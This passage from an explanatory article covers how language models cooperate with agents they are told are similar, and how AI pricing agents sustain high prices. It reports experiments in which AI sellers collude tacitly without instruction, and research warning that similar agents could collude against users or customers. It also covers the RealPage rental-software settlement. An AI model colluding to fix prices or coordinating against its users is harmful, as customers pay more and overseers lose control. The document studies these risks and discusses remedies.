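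One extra comma in either program would prevent cooperation. Later researchers designed more flexible programs, which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues list further obstacles in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). Players rarely have full access to each other's code, and a neural network cannot easily take another network of its own size as input. There are also many equilibria, including some worse than the Nash equilibria of the original game.

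### Cooperating with anyone similar enough

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore let each player see only one number, which measures how different the two players' policies are. In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold θ and cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. Player i observes

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is an error that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently for each player.

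If both thresholds are 1, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. Suppose you lower yours to 0.9 so that you sometimes defect. The true difference is now 0.1, so you cooperate if your error is at most 0.8, and your opponent cooperates if its error is at most 0.9. Your payoff is 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than the 2 you had before. In general, lowering your threshold by a small amount d reduces your probability of cooperating by 2d, which raises your payoff by 2d, but it also reduces your opponent's probability of cooperating by d, which lowers your payoff by 3d. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it would not be if the benefit were less than twice the cost.

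Without noise, a threshold of 1 would be easy to exploit. You could lower yours to 0.4, which would make the difference 0.6. That is above your threshold but below your opponent's, so you would defect and your opponent would cooperate. Only a threshold of zero would be safe, meaning that the policies have to be identical for the players to cooperate. Noise allows players to be more lenient because even a slight difference makes the other player less likely to cooperate. But they can still be too lenient. If both thresholds were 1.5, you could lower yours to 1 and defect half the time while your opponent always cooperated.

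The size of the noise doesn't affect how often the players can cooperate in this example, since they can adjust their thresholds to it, but its shape does. If the errors are normally distributed and the benefit is 2, the players can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium. At a benefit of 3, the limit is about 95%. If the measure contained no information about the policies, mutual defection would be the only equilibrium.

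Players may also fail to find the cooperative equilibrium. With the original uniform errors, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is always defecting. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained randomly initialized neural networks to respond to each other, the networks generally learned to defect. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

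### What language models do

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar another agent's decision-making was to their own. The models then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. The researchers collected ten responses from each model at each score.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Most of them switched between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

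Kundu and colleagues explain the switch with a model in which a player who changes its action expects its opponent to make the same change with a probability equal to the score. In this game, cooperating is better when

score × b > c,

so the predicted threshold is 50%. When the researchers raised the benefit to 5 and 10, the predicted thresholds fell to 20% and 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 then cooperated almost always from scores of 10% to 30% upward. Their written reasoning was mostly about maximising their own payoff, and rarely about the total.

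The models that defected at 100% used the mirror argument in reverse. They reasoned that both players would recognise defection as dominant, so both would defect.

Other tests suggest that the word "similar" has an influence of its own:

- Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the researchers said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.
- When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it. Even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time at a score of 100%.
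- When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

The researchers also computed scores from the models' actual answers to other questions. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection. With scores based on difficult exam questions, they achieved almost none of it. But agreement about moral dilemmas is weak evidence of how a model will play this game. A model that cooperated because of a high score would lose to GPT-5.4 mini, which defects at every score.

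Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. When the opponent's decisions were correlated with theirs, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. In these experiments, the expected correlation seems to matter more than whether the opponent is a copy.

This may explain why simply naming the opponent has inconsistent effects. In their repeated contribution game, Long and Teplica told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 that each was playing itself, when they were playing each other. When both were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less out of 10 per round than when it was told it faced "another AI agent", and Claude gave 0.4 less. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o gave 3.0 more and Claude 3.3 more. These effects shrank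 to about 0.5 points or less after the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasoning.

Models can also infer how similar another agent is without being told. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents that planned ahead settled consistently on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers attribute this to each agent treating its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

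Stronger models may do this more often. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. They also warn that similar agents could use the same reasoning to collude against their users or other people. For example, when the players are competing sellers, customers would be better off if both defected.

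## Sellers who take prices from the same AI model

When competing sellers cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. Sellers who agree to fix prices usually break the law, but sellers who get their prices from the same AI model may never have communicated. If a seller can always earn more by undercutting its rival, the model cannot sustain high prices just by recommending them. But high prices can last if sellers let the model set prices for them, if they punish each other's price cuts, or if the model learns from their pooled results.

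### Would a seller follow the advice?

Cao and Hu (2026), in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, study a market with two sellers, each of which sets either a high or a low price. With one choice of their numbers, the profits are as follows (first seller's profit first):

| | Second prices high | Second prices low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First prices high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| First prices low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

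A seller earns 0.5 more with the low price, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the last section with a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 0.5 and 2 added to every payoff, where pricing high is cooperating. A seller advised to price high gains by pricing low instead, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to price low.

This conclusion depends on undercutting always being profitable, which was not true for the high-cost firms in the first section. Correlated predictions about customers can also weaken competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found that consumers are worse off when firms' predictions are more correlated, and that firms may accept less accurate predictions to coordinate better.

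When undercutting is profitable, two sellers can still keep prices high by letting the same software set them. The software's provider then in effect chooses both prices, and will choose high ones if it wants to maximise its clients' total profit. But either seller could earn 0.5 more by quietly overriding the software, so delegation works only if sellers cannot or do not override it.

Repetition is another. Suppose both sellers price high until one of them cuts its price, and price low forever after that. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned next period. A seller that keeps its price high earns 3 every period, while one that cuts earns 3.5 once and 2 from then on. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

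3/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.5 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Sufficiently patient sellers can therefore sustain high prices without sharing a model. Low prices also remain an equilibrium, so patience makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it.

### How retraining can reward high prices

Cao and Hu's own explanation is retraining. Their model, which they first circulated as *LLM Collusion*, doesn't require sellers to punish each other or even to remember past prices. It works as follows:

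1. In each round, the AI model favours high prices with probability θ, its propensity, and low prices otherwise. This leaning is the same for both sellers.
2. Each seller separately receives a recommendation that matches the leaning with probability ρ, the output fidelity. Both sellers follow their recommendations.
3. After a batch of rounds, the provider compares the average profit of sellers that priced high with that of sellers that priced low. Retraining raises θ if high prices earned more and lowers it if they earned less.

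If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.85, the two sellers get the same recommendation 74.5% of the time. A seller that prices high earns 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 = 2.62 on average, while one that prices low earns 0.255 × 3.5 + 0.745 × 2 = 2.38. Retraining therefore makes the model recommend high prices more often, even though every seller that priced high could have earned 0.5 more by cutting its price.

High prices look better in this comparison because a seller that prices high usually has a rival that does too. Evidential decision theory compares actions the same way. If the provider instead assigned each seller's price independently at random, low prices would do better by 0.5. Asker and colleagues found in 2024 that whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether an algorithm learns from what other prices would have earned, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026).

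The critical fidelity follows from the same comparison. Let d be the probability that a seller's rival prices high when the seller prices high, minus the probability that the rival prices high when the seller prices low. In Cao and Hu's general version, two sellers with high prices earn 2r each, two with low prices earn 2 each, and if their prices differ, the high-priced seller earns r and the other earns 2 + r. Here r is between 1 and 2, and the table above uses r = 1.5. The average advantage of high prices in the data is

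rd − (2 − r).

The difference d is largest when θ is 1/2. It then equals the chance that the two recommendations agree minus the chance that they differ, which is (2ρ − 1)². High prices can therefore look better only if r(2ρ − 1)² > 2 − r, or

ρ > ½ [1 + √((2 − r)/r)].

For r = 1.5, the threshold for ρ is about 0.789. Below it, low prices earn more at every value of θ, so θ falls to zero wherever it starts. Above it, there are two stable outcomes. If ρ is 0.85, for example, θ falls to zero when it starts below 0.154 and otherwise settles at 0.846.

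When the model rarely favours high prices, a high recommendation is usually stray, and the rival undercuts the seller that follows it, which pushes θ down further. When the model nearly always favours high prices, a stray low recommendation lets a seller profitably undercut its rival, which stops θ from reaching 1. At θ = 0.846, sellers price high about 74% of the time and earn 2.74 on average, compared with 2.15 in the low-price outcome. The occasional low prices would make the pattern harder to detect. With perfect fidelity, there are no stray recommendations, and θ rises to 1 from any starting point above zero.

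Firms usually want consistent recommendations, so they may choose settings that raise fidelity, but overriding recommendations lowers it. If ρ is 0.85 but each seller replaces one recommendation in five with a coin toss, the effective fidelity is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78, which is just low enough to restore competition. Cao and Hu expect a mix of AI providers to have a similar effect.

Retraining less often can make high prices more likely, because larger batches contain less noise. In simulations with ρ = 0.85 and a starting propensity of 0.5, Cao and Hu found that 15% of runs reached the high-price outcome with one round per batch, 70% with four, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. If the starting propensity had been below 0.154, larger batches would have made low prices more likely.

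The theory assumes that the provider can tell which prices were profitable and retrains the model to favour them. Cao and Hu argue that a provider could infer profitability from whether sellers keep following the model's advice. Even so, the theory seems to fit a specialist pricing service better than a general chatbot, which learns from many kinds of conversation. Cao and Hu also leave open what would happen with more than two sellers, or if the AI adapted its advice to each seller's history.

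### What happens when the sellers differ

Most experiments study repeated pricing without retraining. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models told to maximise long-run profit soon charged more than the competitive price, without being told to collude. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), prices rose when Fish and colleagues inserted worries about price wars into the models' notes. This suggests that the prospect of retaliation was part of the reason for the high prices.

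Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether such collusion survives when sellers differ. Most of their sellers were copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, well behind today's best models. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, was 1.92.

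| Pair of sellers | Price | Above competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient copies | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient copy, one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient copies, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient copy and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient copy and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
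| Patient 32-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |

The pairs with a Q-learning agent never settled, so the price reported for each is the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last round.

The theory of repeated games predicts the direction of the first two reductions. Both sellers have to be patient, since an impatient one will undercut. They also have to notice price cuts. If a seller detects a rival's cut with probability m, and detection triggers low prices forever, the condition on the rival's patience in the earlier example becomes

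δ ≥ 0.5/(0.5 + m).

The required δ is 1/3 if price cuts are always detected and 0.83 if they are detected only 10% of the time. In one of the experiments with unequal data, the seller that could not see its rival's prices kept its price at 1.60, and the other undercut it by settling at 1.55.

The models of different sizes took longer to settle, 458 rounds on average instead of 195, but their prices ended up almost as high. The larger model set a price early and the smaller one learned to follow it. Both were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with the same goal and the same information. A regulator that counted them as two independent pricing systems would therefore overestimate their diversity. Differences in goals, information or responses to a rival's prices matter more than differences in size.

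The Q-learning result is harder to interpret because the agent had trained with another Q-learning agent. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that collusion between such agents is fragile when they meet new rivals, since their strategies fit the partners they trained with. The low prices may therefore reflect the agent's unfamiliarity with its new rival as well as the difference in algorithms.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient copies set prices 57% above the competitive level. Diversity again lowered prices, to 36% above that level when the copies differed in patience and 42% when they differed in data. Two copies that valued only current profit priced 29% below the competitive level, so this model did not reliably find the competitive price even when collusion offered no benefit.

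Adding sellers also brought prices closer to the competitive level, though perhaps by less than Keppo and colleagues reported. With three, four and five copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, prices were 2.00, 1.63 and 1.51. They reported these as 36%, 11% and 3% above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter the market. The same demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level.

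### Does it help to mix AI companies?

Lee tested models from four companies in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest version of each model with as little reasoning as possible. If three sellers charged the monopoly price of 2.05, the fourth could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. Four copies of Claude still earned 79% of the possible gain over competitive profits, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT earned none of the gain because its prices drifted above the monopoly price and never settled.

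Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, while those that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller using each company's model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. This shows that buying models from different companies is not enough to prevent collusion in repeated play. It doesn't contradict Cao and Hu, whose argument is about retraining on shared results.

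In mixed markets, sellers using DeepSeek earned the most, followed by those using Claude, Gemini and GPT. Sellers using Gemini did the most to raise prices, but their rivals charged slightly less and took more of the sales. Regulators who looked only for the most profitable seller could miss the one that led prices up.

Telling models not to collude has had mixed results. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, this instruction reduced the price charged by two patient copies of GPT-5-mini from 2.31 to 1.04, just above their cost of 1. Garra found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but did not eliminate collusion. Deducting expected damages from profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random lowered them further.

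### Who loses from high prices?

Total welfare includes both customers' surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) and sellers' profits, so it can fall only a little when collusion harms customers a lot. In Keppo and colleagues' market, raising both prices from 1.47 to 1.80 would reduce customers' surplus by about 41% and increase sellers' profits by about 46%. Total welfare would fall by only about 7%, because most of the customers' loss would go to the sellers.

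The best possible welfare, reached when prices equal costs, is about 1.01 times welfare at the competitive price and 1.09 times welfare at the collusive price. Customers could therefore be paying the collusive price even if the price of anarchy is close to 1.

### Rental software and the RealPage case

Antitrust law prohibits explicit collusion, in which competitors agree to fix prices, but generally permits tacit collusion, in which they keep prices high independently, each knowing what the others are doing (SCOCAblog, *The Limits of Competition Regulation in an AI Driven Market*). This distinction is harder to apply when competitors use the same pricing software, because they can share data and methods through the vendor without speaking to each other.

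The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. It alleged that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to align their rents. RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would restrict several of the ways in which shared software can raise prices:

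- **Shared data.** The software could not use competing landlords' nonpublic data to recommend rents, apart from a narrow exception for properties without enough data of their own. RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases.
- **Shared methods.** RealPage could not use the same artificial supply or demand curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area.
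- **Automatic acceptance.** Landlords would have to set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically. RealPage could not reward them for accepting recommendations or make it harder to override them.

The court has entered final judgments against two landlords in the case, Greystar and LivCor. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) with Greystar, entered in March, also forbids the company to agree with competing landlords to use the same software. *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reported the LivCor judgment on 1 July. RealPage's own judgment appears to have still been awaiting approval that month. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with a third landlord, Willow Bridge, filed on 6 July, made some permissions depend on the court entering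 the RealPage judgment.

The RealPage terms would limit the feedback that Cao and Hu's model depends on, since the software would learn less from competitors' recent results. Easier overrides could also reduce the effective fidelity. But landlords could still independently choose the same software, and it could still use publicly advertised rents. Patient landlords who can see each other's advertised rents may be able to keep rents high without confidential data.

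Courts and states have not settled on one approach to common pricing software. In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court took a more lenient view of software that recommended prices to hotels. The hotels usually followed the recommendations but did not have to. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the ruling was wrong. He notes in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that California has since banned distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt its prices.

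### Could the software simply be better at pricing?

Prices can be higher without collusion. Software that forecasts demand well may raise rents when many people want to move in and lower them when flats would otherwise stand empty. Pooled data can also help a new building with no rental history, which is why the proposed judgment allows limited use of other owners' data from outside the area. RealPage says its data has historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal (2025). The settlement ended the government's case against RealPage without a trial, so the case did not test that claim.

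Occupancy can help separate the two explanations. If demand is unchanged, landlords who coordinate will usually have higher rents and more empty flats, while a landlord who corrects a rent that was too high will fill more flats. Researchers who look only at rents could mistake a response to strong demand for collusion.

Researchers can also compare markets where one seller has adopted the software with markets where all have. Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that in local German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose by 28% after both had adopted pricing software, but did not rise when only one had. Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this, because a single adopter should have benefited from it too.
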